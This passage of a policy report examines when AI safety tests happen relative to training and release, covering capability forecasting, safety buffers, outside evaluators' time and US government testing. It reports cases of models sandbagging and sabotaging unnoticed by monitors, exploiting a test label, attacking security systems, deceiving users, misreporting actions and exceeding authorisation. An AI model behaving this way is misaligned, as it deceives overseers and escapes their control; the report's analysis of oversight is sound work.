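When a developer releases a model through a service, users send requests over the internet and the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can therefore still add a filter, ban a user, limit access to certain customers or withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Because the model still took reckless shortcuts at times, the company also urged these partners not to use it where a mistake could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

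According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer that can quickly change a deployment can use it to gather evidence while keeping the option to intervene. The Forum adds that this mainly helps with risks that grow gradually. If the first serious misuse is a disaster, being able to withdraw the model the next day helps little.

Withdrawing a model also becomes more disruptive as customers come to depend on it. Businesses may have to adapt their software to a replacement, repeat their own tests and explain interruptions to their customers, while the developer loses revenue and trust. Withdrawal can also reduce safety. If Anthropic withdrew Mythos Preview, its partners would lose a tool for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

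The cost-loss model shows how a rising cost of withdrawal can make a reversible release nearly permanent. In an invented example, withdrawing a dangerous model would prevent a further loss of 100. If withdrawal costs 2 in the first week, it is justified when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. If it costs 20 a year later, the chance has to be above 20%. A finding that puts the chance at 10% would therefore justify withdrawal in the first week but not a year later, even though the developer could still switch the model off. A developer can keep the cost down by leaving an older model available as a replacement, or by blocking only the dangerous use.

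Customers may object to losing a model even when a replacement is available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can remove the file from its website and stop supporting the model, but it can't delete other people's copies, see how they are used or make anyone install a new filter. Users can also train the model further, which may remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights is therefore almost as clear a point of no return as firing a bomb, although the harm may take much longer to appear.

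A leak can have the same result. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone put them on a public file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests didn't stop people from sharing copies.

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can host the model first and learn from its use while it can still withdraw the model. Hosting would not reveal what people can do only with the weights, so testers should also try to remove the safeguards and test the altered model before publication.

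## Forecasting dangerous capabilities before a training run

Only a forecast of a model's abilities can inform the decision to train it. In the release example, a developer that has to spend 3 on training and can't test the finished model should train the model only if the chance of danger is below about 3.3%, so the usual 4% is slightly too high. A forecast that lowered the chance to 1% for a particular model would make the run worth 4.9, while one that raised it to 10% would make the run a waste of money, because the developer would have to hold the model back.

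Researchers mostly forecast scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and someone then has to judge what a score means for safety. Researchers can base these forecasts on smaller models or on trends across many models. They can also use saved versions of the model itself, but only once training is under way.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

*Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that developers routinely use small experiments to plan large training runs. To forecast a large model's abilities, a developer trains several small models and measures each one's loss, or how badly it predicts text. The developer then fits a curve to the losses, extends it to the planned size, and converts the predicted loss into a benchmark score.

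Researchers had shown by about 2020 that loss falls smoothly as developers add data, computation and model size. Predicting a model's score on a specific task from its loss is much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply. The last pattern is the most worrying for safety because developers can't see the rise coming from small models' scores.

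The 39% doesn't measure how far off a forecast would be, and on some of the irregular tasks a forecaster would overestimate performance rather than underestimate it. But small changes in the set-up also mattered. On one test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study and improved steadily in another, although both studies trained their models on the same text. A developer therefore can't assume that a trend seen on one task will hold for the next.

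Forecasts also depend on how much less computation the earlier models used than the model being predicted. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a backtest, which is a forecast of a known result made without using that result. Researchers predicted the score of the model trained with the most computation in one family from models trained with less. The forecasts were useful when the earlier models included some trained with at least about a hundredth of that model's computation, and unreliable otherwise. If this holds more widely, a developer could learn a lot from a pilot run that uses 1% of the computation planned for the real one. However, the result covers only one benchmark and a model that is small by current standards.

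Better forecasting methods may help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted curve with a neural network that learns from past training runs. The network predicted scores more accurately than the usual curves, even for types of model and training data not included in those runs.

### Trends across many models

Forecasters outside a company can't train its small models, but they can look at how quickly published models have improved. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of using this record to forecast benchmark scores. Each starts from either a model's release date or the computation used to train it. Two predict the score directly. The other four first predict the model's general ability, then convert that into a score. They measure general ability with either an Elo rating, based on which of two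 chatbot answers people prefer, or a single number that summarises the model's results on several benchmarks.

They backtested all six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of the best newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Intermediate step | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
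|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of benchmark results | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Even the smallest of these errors matters near a threshold. Suppose a developer treats a score of 75% as a warning and the forecast is 70%. With normally distributed errors of 8.2 points, the model still has about a 27% chance of reaching the warning level. The size of these errors is also uncertain, because few models in the sample were the best of their time.

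The most accurate method, forecasting from release dates, is of limited use for a particular training decision. It gives some indication of what the field will be able to do by a given date, but a developer can't use it to estimate how much more dangerous its next model would be if it doubled the size of the training run.

Developers can turn the same base model into many finished models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a high but attainable score, one that 98% of models trained with a given amount of computation stay below. The researchers fitted these estimates to one period's models and checked them against the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models scoring below the estimates was within two percentage points of the intended 98%, so no more than about 4% exceeded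 them. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the earlier estimates.

This is probably the best evidence that such forecasts can hold from one generation of models to the next. However, Zhang and colleagues checked the line only at amounts of computation that appeared in both periods. Their test shows what to expect from a newer model trained with a familiar amount of computation, but the most dangerous run may use more than any before it.

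### Warning signs during training

Saved versions of a model can still inform the decision to continue training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), researchers looked for an early sign of the simple ability to continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. They predicted that a component that tracks the previous word would form first, and it did in both families of open models on which they tested this. In one family, the component had formed by 8 billion tokens (fragments of words) of training, and the ability had appeared by 12 billion. In the other, the figures were 1 billion and 21 billion.

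The researchers already understood this ability well enough to know what to look for. To get the same kind of warning about breaking into computer systems, for example, a developer would first have to find out which simpler skills or components come before it. Deciding when an ability has appeared can also be difficult. The researchers first set the threshold at half of the highest score in a run, but one odd result late in training distorted it, so they switched to fixed thresholds.

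Large developers use rougher signs. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they flag planned runs that may need extra attention based on the amount of computation, the type of data and any major technical improvements. Some then track loss or benchmark scores during training and investigate sharp departures from the pattern of earlier models. Some have also begun to give partial credit on difficult tasks, so that progress shows up before a model can complete them. A surprisingly low score deserves a check too, since the test may be faulty or the model may be doing badly on purpose.

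### What a benchmark forecast leaves out

Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score would leave the potential for harm uncertain. The Forum acknowledges that developers can't yet reliably predict how a higher score will translate into real-world ability. A model might answer more questions about viruses correctly without being much more help to someone in a laboratory, or the last few points of improvement might make it much more helpful.

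Rare behaviour is even harder to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports a test on eleven open models, using about 86,000 user messages that a filter had marked as toxic. The researchers measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with a word from a blocklist. They used a sample of 44 messages to forecast the highest such probability in a larger set. For every model, the forecast was too low for at least some sizes of the larger set. Bigger models weren't clearly easier to predict. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, at the set size where each model's forecast was furthest below the true value, it was too low by a factor of 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

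Those figures cover only one measure and one set of messages, but they fit Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview, whose worst behaviour was too rare to appear in a short review.

### Why test results go out of date

Once a model exists, a developer can test its abilities instead of forecasting them. But the test measures what the model could do that day, with the tools the testers gave it. The model's abilities may increase afterwards for three reasons.

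After testing a model, the developer may train it further. In Zhang and colleagues' data, base models already did nearly as well as the best finished models on tests of knowledge, but much worse on mathematics and on following instructions. A test halfway through development could therefore measure a model's knowledge fairly accurately but badly underestimate what the finished model will be able to do.

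Other people may also build better tools for a model. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. The best public system built around the same model solved 62% without any change to the model's weights.

Finally, users may use more computation on each task by letting the model reason for longer or try repeatedly. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and the user can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 89%. Pimpale and colleagues warn that their forecasts leave out recent advances of this kind, so they may be too low.

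There is little good evidence on how fast improvements made after the main training add up. Anthropic informally estimated in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that they had been worth as much as tripling the training computation every year. These improvements matter most if the developer has published the weights, since it can't add safeguards later.

### Calculating the safety buffer

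Because abilities keep growing between tests, a developer should act before a test shows that a model is dangerous. The worst case is a model that falls just short of the trigger on the day of a test. Nobody tests again until the interval is over, the new tests take time, and the developer then has to build the safeguards. If growth continues throughout, the trigger has to sit below the dangerous level by at least

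safety buffer = growth rate × (interval between tests + length of testing + time to build safeguards)

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a growth rate to work with. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. If a developer tests every three months (0.25 years), testing takes about five weeks (0.1 years) and safeguards take six months (0.5 years), then

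14 × (0.25 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 11.9 points

The three times are illustrative, and the index measures general ability. Setting a real buffer would require a growth rate for the dangerous ability itself, such as finding flaws in software, because that ability could grow faster or slower than the index. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a developer's unreleased models may already be further ahead.

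In this example, the safeguards account for 7 of the 11.9 points. Halving the time they take would save 3.5 points, while testing twice as often would save only 1.75. Preparing faster can help more than getting information more often, as it can in hurricane evacuations.

### When progress jumps

The formula assumes steady growth, but scores rise in steps as new models are released. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the index, above both the previous high of 169 and the earlier trend. The table shows how a 5-point jump just after the first test would affect the buffer. It assumes that danger begins at 190, an invented figure, which puts the trigger at 178.1.

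| Years since the first test | What happens | Score on trend | Score with the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model falls just short of the trigger | 178.1 | 178.1 |
| 0.25 | The next test begins | 181.6 | 186.6 |
| 0.35 | The results arrive | 183.0 | 188.0 |
| 0.85 | The safeguards are ready | 190.0 | 195.0 |

Ordinary growth alone would use up the 11.9-point buffer by the time the safeguards are ready, which leaves no room for a jump of 5 points. With the jump, the model reaches the dangerous level after about six months, more than four months before the safeguards arrive. Covering both growth and the jump would take a buffer of 16.9 points.

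Counting all 5 points as extra growth somewhat overstates the jump in the record, because the existing trend would have produced part of the rise anyway. The jump for a single developer could be larger, though. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record, so Anthropic's best earlier model scored at most 169.

In the example, testing as soon as the model's abilities jump, instead of on the next scheduled date, would greatly shorten the delay in safeguards, to less than six weeks. This is a reason to tie tests to growth in ability as well as to the calendar.

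### How Anthropic set its test intervals

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, committed the company to test for dangerous abilities every three months and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of training. Effective compute is roughly the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same ability with older methods. Anthropic also aimed for its tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of concern.

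A model that just missed the trigger could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and by another half during it (4 × 1.5 = 6). If training ran at a constant speed, a test that started on day 60 would have to finish by day 90. Anthropic later estimated that progress averaged about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, the whole buffer would last six months.

The policy left no room in the buffer for developing safeguards, because Anthropic planned to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. A pause removes the last term from the formula and, in the index example, reduces the buffer from 11.9 to 4.9 points. But the developer has to be willing to stop, and a pause doesn't prevent outsiders from building better tools for models that are already in use.

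Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's abilities before training it, including the chance that the model would need the next level of safeguards. These forecasts were only meant to inform executives and the board, so a worrying one didn't oblige the company to act.

Anthropic revised the numerical rules after about a year. In October 2024 it extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It kept the fourfold rule but dropped the sixfold buffer. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still lists the problems the company had found. One round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area had not been designed around the sixfold buffer. The company concluded that nobody could yet predict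 with confidence how large a buffer should be.

Instead of keeping the fixed buffer, Anthropic required its staff to argue that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances, and to forecast informally how much its test results would improve by the next round of testing. If staff couldn't make that argument, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Ideally, testing and the resulting decision would take about a month. If a model was only just below a threshold, the company could allow less than a fourfold increase before the next test.

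In the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic objected that the new interval was weaker than the old one. On the index, three more months without a test would add 3.5 points to the buffer. Better tests could make up for this if they removed a larger error. In a comment on the post, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that the earlier tests had significantly underestimated the models' abilities, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that this did not matter much. The longer interval was therefore defensible, but dropping the numerical buffer at the same time made it harder for outsiders to check whether the remaining margin was wide enough.

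Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026 with regular risk reports. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company acknowledges that it can't specify in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, which makes any buffer difficult to calculate. Other developers have a similar problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. But when they scored twelve companies' policies, every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and a company needs to define that level before it can set a buffer below it.

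### The cost of acting too soon

A wide buffer can lead a developer to build safeguards long before a model needs them. If growth slowed to 7 points a year, a model that had just reached the trigger would take 1.7 years to become dangerous, and the safeguards would be ready 10 to 13 months early. In the meantime, they might block legitimate work, and staff who had seen several triggers prove premature might take the next one less seriously. Anthropic gave the risk of overly conservative tests as one reason it no longer fixes them in advance.

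How wide the buffer should be depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose the loss is 1 for every point by which the safeguards come too early and 9 for every point by which they come too late. Widening the buffer by a point then adds 1 to the loss if growth would have stayed within it and removes 9 if it wouldn't, so the developer should keep widening it until the chance of being late falls to 1 in 10. If growth over the 0.85 years is forecast to be 11.9 points, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 4 points, the right buffer is about 17 points. Halving the error would reduce it to about 14.5. Better forecasts therefore let a developer put off expensive safeguards without being late more often.

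A trigger also doesn't have to activate every safeguard at once. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have paused and checked whether a test had been too conservative before deciding what to do. This avoids some unnecessary expense, but agreeing beforehand on what evidence would override the trigger would be safer, much as disaster relief agencies agree on their triggers before a forecast arrives.

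Developers can also prepare safeguards early and turn them on later. For example, a company could design and test a filter against weapons questions well before it needs one, but switch it on only when a model gets close to the threshold. If this cut the time from trigger to working safeguards from six months to about five weeks, the basic buffer would shrink from 11.9 points to 6.3. The company would still pay for some safeguards it turned out not to need, but they would disrupt users for less time.

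## Testing between the end of training and public release

Tests of a finished model before public release come too late to prevent theft or harm inside the company during training, but the developer can still use the results to stop the release, delay it or add safeguards. To do so, the developer has to understand the results and have enough time left to fix the problems they reveal.

### What has to fit into the window

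| Step | What it involves | Does more money make it faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the model | Choosing a version close to the final one, making a copy that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, giving testers access | Slightly, but testers can't start on the final version until it exists |
| Drawing out its abilities | Finding the prompts, tools and extra training that get the best results | Partly, but each round depends on what the last one showed |
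| Running the tests | Automated tasks, attacks on the safeguards, studies with people | Mostly for automated tasks, hardly at all for long studies |
| Repairing the tests | Finding leaked answers and grading errors, then running the tests again | Partly, but many faults appear only in the results |
| Interpreting the results | Judging what the scores mean for real harm | Slightly |
| Fixing problems | Training the model further, adding filters or monitoring | Partly |
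| Retesting | Repeating the relevant tests on the changed model | As much as for the original tests |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models, often before release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) gives typical times for this work. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If the results are worrying, AISI moves on to tests with more manual work, which take another week or two. The most thorough tests, with expert attackers and sometimes studies of human users, can take several weeks. Testing a model at every stage would therefore take at least five weeks, if "several" means three or more.

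Money speeds up testing most when the tests can run in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. One part used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent. If the work divides up perfectly, that would take more than eight days on a thousand chips and 20 hours on ten thousand.

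A single long task is harder to speed up. OpenAI asked Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and break into it. With help from up to 64 AI assistants, Astra succeeded after 29 hours. Experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. More computers would have let OpenAI test more browsers at once, but nobody could have ordered the second attempt before noticing the missing protections.

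Studies with people have a similar limit. A study that gives novices eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks takes at least eight weeks, however many take part. AISI doesn't try to run one for every danger. It uses such studies to learn what level of ability would be worrying, and can then track that ability with cheaper automated tests.

Sometimes testers have to wait for new material. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of exercises based on known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws in training. In one exercise it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently, between June and August 2026.

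Testers can avoid this wait by buying information about unpublished flaws, but this is expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the evaluation company EquiStamp puts the price at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, so 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. EquiStamp would also have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

### From a first score to a tested fix

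A model's first score often understates what a determined user could get out of it. AISI therefore tries different prompts and settings, trains the model further, breaks its safeguards and connects it to software tools. It does this using tasks that are not in the final test, because tuning the set-up on the test would exaggerate the model's ability.

Refusals can also hide a model's ability. On OpenAI's test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for the questions it refused. A refusal counts as a failure when a test measures what the model can do, but as a success when it measures the model's safeguards. OpenAI recommends that evaluators state what claim a test is supposed to support.

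The tests often need repairs. In one biology test, Astra had to pick out proteins that would bind to a target. Astra wasn't supposed to know that each set of five contained only one right answer, but some versions worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true". Staff noticed by reading records of the model's work, and OpenAI retired the test. OpenAI also found that the public grading software for a cybersecurity test couldn't reliably identify the cause of a flaw, so it added another AI agent to check.

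Sound tests of the same model can give different impressions. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The targets were different, so both findings may be right. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's results alone, it would have had a weaker case for placing Astra at its Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

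If a developer fixes a problem after testing, the results no longer fully describe the model it will release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though the government's testers at AISI couldn't properly test the final version. OpenAI said that it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. The fix may well have worked, but Transformer objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

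### How long outside evaluators have had

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators' time with a model ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. With one to three weeks, evaluators can use existing tests to find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that fail.

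The individual cases in the table come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that quotes evaluators' reports and system cards (the safety documents developers publish about their models). An AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the individual entries are less certain than the overall pattern.

| Model | Evaluator | Reported time |
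|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, with access from 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | access from 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
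| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which studies biological risks | 8 days |

None of these evaluators reported as much as four weeks of work. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The table can't confirm a general trend, because it mixes different evaluators and leaves out the many models with no published figure.

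Limited testing time can weaken an evaluation or prevent it. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it tested o3 and o4-mini in a relatively short time, with only simple tools, and that more effort would probably raise the scores. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release. According to miclchen's list, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop.

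The release example from earlier in this report shows when a longer window is worth having. Suppose one week of testing would catch 50% of dangerous models and four weeks would catch 80%, with false alarms for 10% of safe models in both cases. The short test is then worth 3.04 and the long one 5.44. If delay costs 1 a month, the three extra weeks cost about 0.7, so the developer should take them. They would stop being worthwhile if they raised the share of dangerous models caught by less than about nine percentage points. (The catch rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how they change with time.)

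Giving evaluators more time can also cause problems. Charnock and colleagues note that the developer has to supervise the evaluators for longer, and that the model may change so much in 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. Evaluators could avoid some of this by building and debugging their tests on an early version and repeating them on the final one, but only if they get access to both.

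Extra days also help less if evaluators have limited access to the model. Axios reports that they often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Charnock and colleagues write that most evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers. Letting them train the model further or examine its inner workings can reveal abilities that questions alone would miss, but it also makes company secrets easier to leak.

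Evaluators have little power to insist on better terms. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to maintain good relations with them. He attributes the short testing windows and limited access to this dependence.

### Tests that finish late and documents that appear late

Like the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere, a safety document published after a decision may describe work done before the decision. OpenAI says it helps outside assessors publish more detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy, so a report may come out weeks after a release even if the company had the results beforehand.

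For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model for safety before the release. If so, the tests were done in time to inform Google's decision, and only the model card was late. When GPT-5.5 was released, however, AISI had not checked its final safeguards.

Sometimes there is no document for the version people are using. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, it published a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI may have tested the Pro version thoroughly, but outsiders couldn't tell from the card.

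Late publication still matters to everyone else who has a decision to make. A hospital deciding whether to use a model, or a government deciding whether to restrict it, can start considering the results only once the developer publishes them or shares them privately.

A document can also appear on time and need corrections later. OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release, 3 September 2026. The card included results from alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its users and developers intend. Six days later, OpenAI added that the absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly, and added results from updated versions of some alignment tests. A customer who read the card on the first day had less accurate information than one who waited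 three weeks, though this doesn't show that the release was a mistake.

### Releases that tests delayed or stopped

The clearest case of a test result arriving in time to inform a release decision is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes used outside tools when this would be unsafe.

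The model had improved in other ways. It was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within permitted limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI stopped the release but planned to look for the cause of the problem and keep refining the underlying model.

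OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly good evidence that test results can change a release decision, because the company gave up something by not releasing the model. But customers already had GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up less by holding back an update than it would have by holding back its only advanced model. It was also under scrutiny after its models had broken into other companies' systems. Jain said the new model "didn't quite meet the bar", but without a published bar, outsiders can't tell whether a similar result would stop the next release.

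OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra but did not stop it. After warning on 7 August 2026 that the model might be Critical for cyberattacks, the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, Axios reported. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

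The warning came 27 days before the release, and OpenAI used the time to determine what the model could do and to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also added monitoring that can stop the model during a task, and at first limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

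OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, before those four weeks began, and it kept looking for weaknesses after the release. Its automated attacks had found new jailbreaks, and the system card says the company was still testing its fixes against new and adapted attacks.

OpenAI also delayed a release that it couldn't reverse. Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model* reports that in July 2025 the company postponed publishing a new model's weights to run more safety tests. It published the weights the following month. The tests affected the release date, but the delay doesn't show whether any result changed the model.

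### Releases that went ahead despite bad results

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra despite some worrying results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model's written reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour. When instructed to, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. In one set of tests on reasoning of similar length, it followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of control could help a model hide its intentions.

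OpenAI argued for releasing Astra anyway on the grounds that it was less likely to misbehave in the first place. In one test, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking exercises and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also found that a monitor that could see both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught nearly all the sabotage in one set of tests.

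But AISI found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had this result before the release. The two findings could both be true, since a model can improve in one situation and get worse in another, but they make it harder to accept a general claim that the model is better aligned. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* also argues that OpenAI's evidence doesn't justify some of its conclusions, including the claim that the model can't hide one line of reasoning inside another.

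Outsiders can question reasoning of this kind, but they usually can't repeat the tests or see which results the company left out. A developer that releases a model after a bad result may have added a safeguard or accepted one risk to reduce another, so the release doesn't prove that it ignored the result. Testing may also have had an effect even if no delay was announced, since many fixes never become public. To judge whether testing influenced a decision, outsiders would need to know when the result arrived, what release date the developer had planned, and what result it had said would change the plan. For GPT-6.1 Astra, they know roughly the first two. OpenAI says it won't accept further losses in monitoring beyond a limit without new ways of demonstrating good behaviour, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

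### Government testing in the United States

The US government also tests models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards, so government experts can look for abilities that refusals would hide. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, where those experts can use information that a private evaluator may not have.

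President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), added a second route on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers that take part can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", organisations that get it early to help protect important systems.

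The order counts the 30 days back from the partners' access, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. If the public gets the model later, the developer may have extra time to respond. The 30 days are also a maximum, because the order's wording is "up to". The European code's 20 business days are about as long but are a minimum for most evaluations. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

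The developer needs part of the 30 days to understand and fix problems. If the government's tests and report took 25 days, only 5 would remain before the planned release date, far fewer than the 27 days between OpenAI's public warning about GPT-6 Astra and the model's release. The developer could postpone the date, but the order doesn't require it to, and explicitly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence or approval process.

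The government has other powers. In June 2026 it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before they became available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. Cooperation may therefore be less voluntary in practice than the order suggests, because a developer that refuses might expect the government to act later.

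Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials said they had finished the framework by the August deadline but wouldn't publish it. The framework is meant to set confidentiality and security rules and specify which partners get early access. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), companies at a White House meeting that month agreed to the arrangement. The public and much of the industry still didn't know which models were covered, what the thresholds were, or who the partners were.

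The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since developers could train a model to do well on published questions and attackers could learn from them. These reasons apply less clearly to rules about deadlines and eligibility. The order classifies the measuring process but not the framework. Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether tests are done on time. If the government completed a test after the partners already had a model, the public might never find out.

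The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that independent, government-funded research centres assess the models, and that officials publish criteria for trusted partners. It accepts that another assessor would take more time, but says this is manageable because the centres already have suitable staff and secure facilities. Within a 30-day limit, though, a second assessment would leave the developer less time to respond.

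The order's measuring process covers only hacking abilities. GPT-6.1 Astra's main problems were deception and acting without permission, so a developer could follow the framework fully without the government testing for either. CAISI's agreements are broader, but a company's own tests may still be the only ones that catch such problems before release.

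## Assessing before each release or on a fixed schedule

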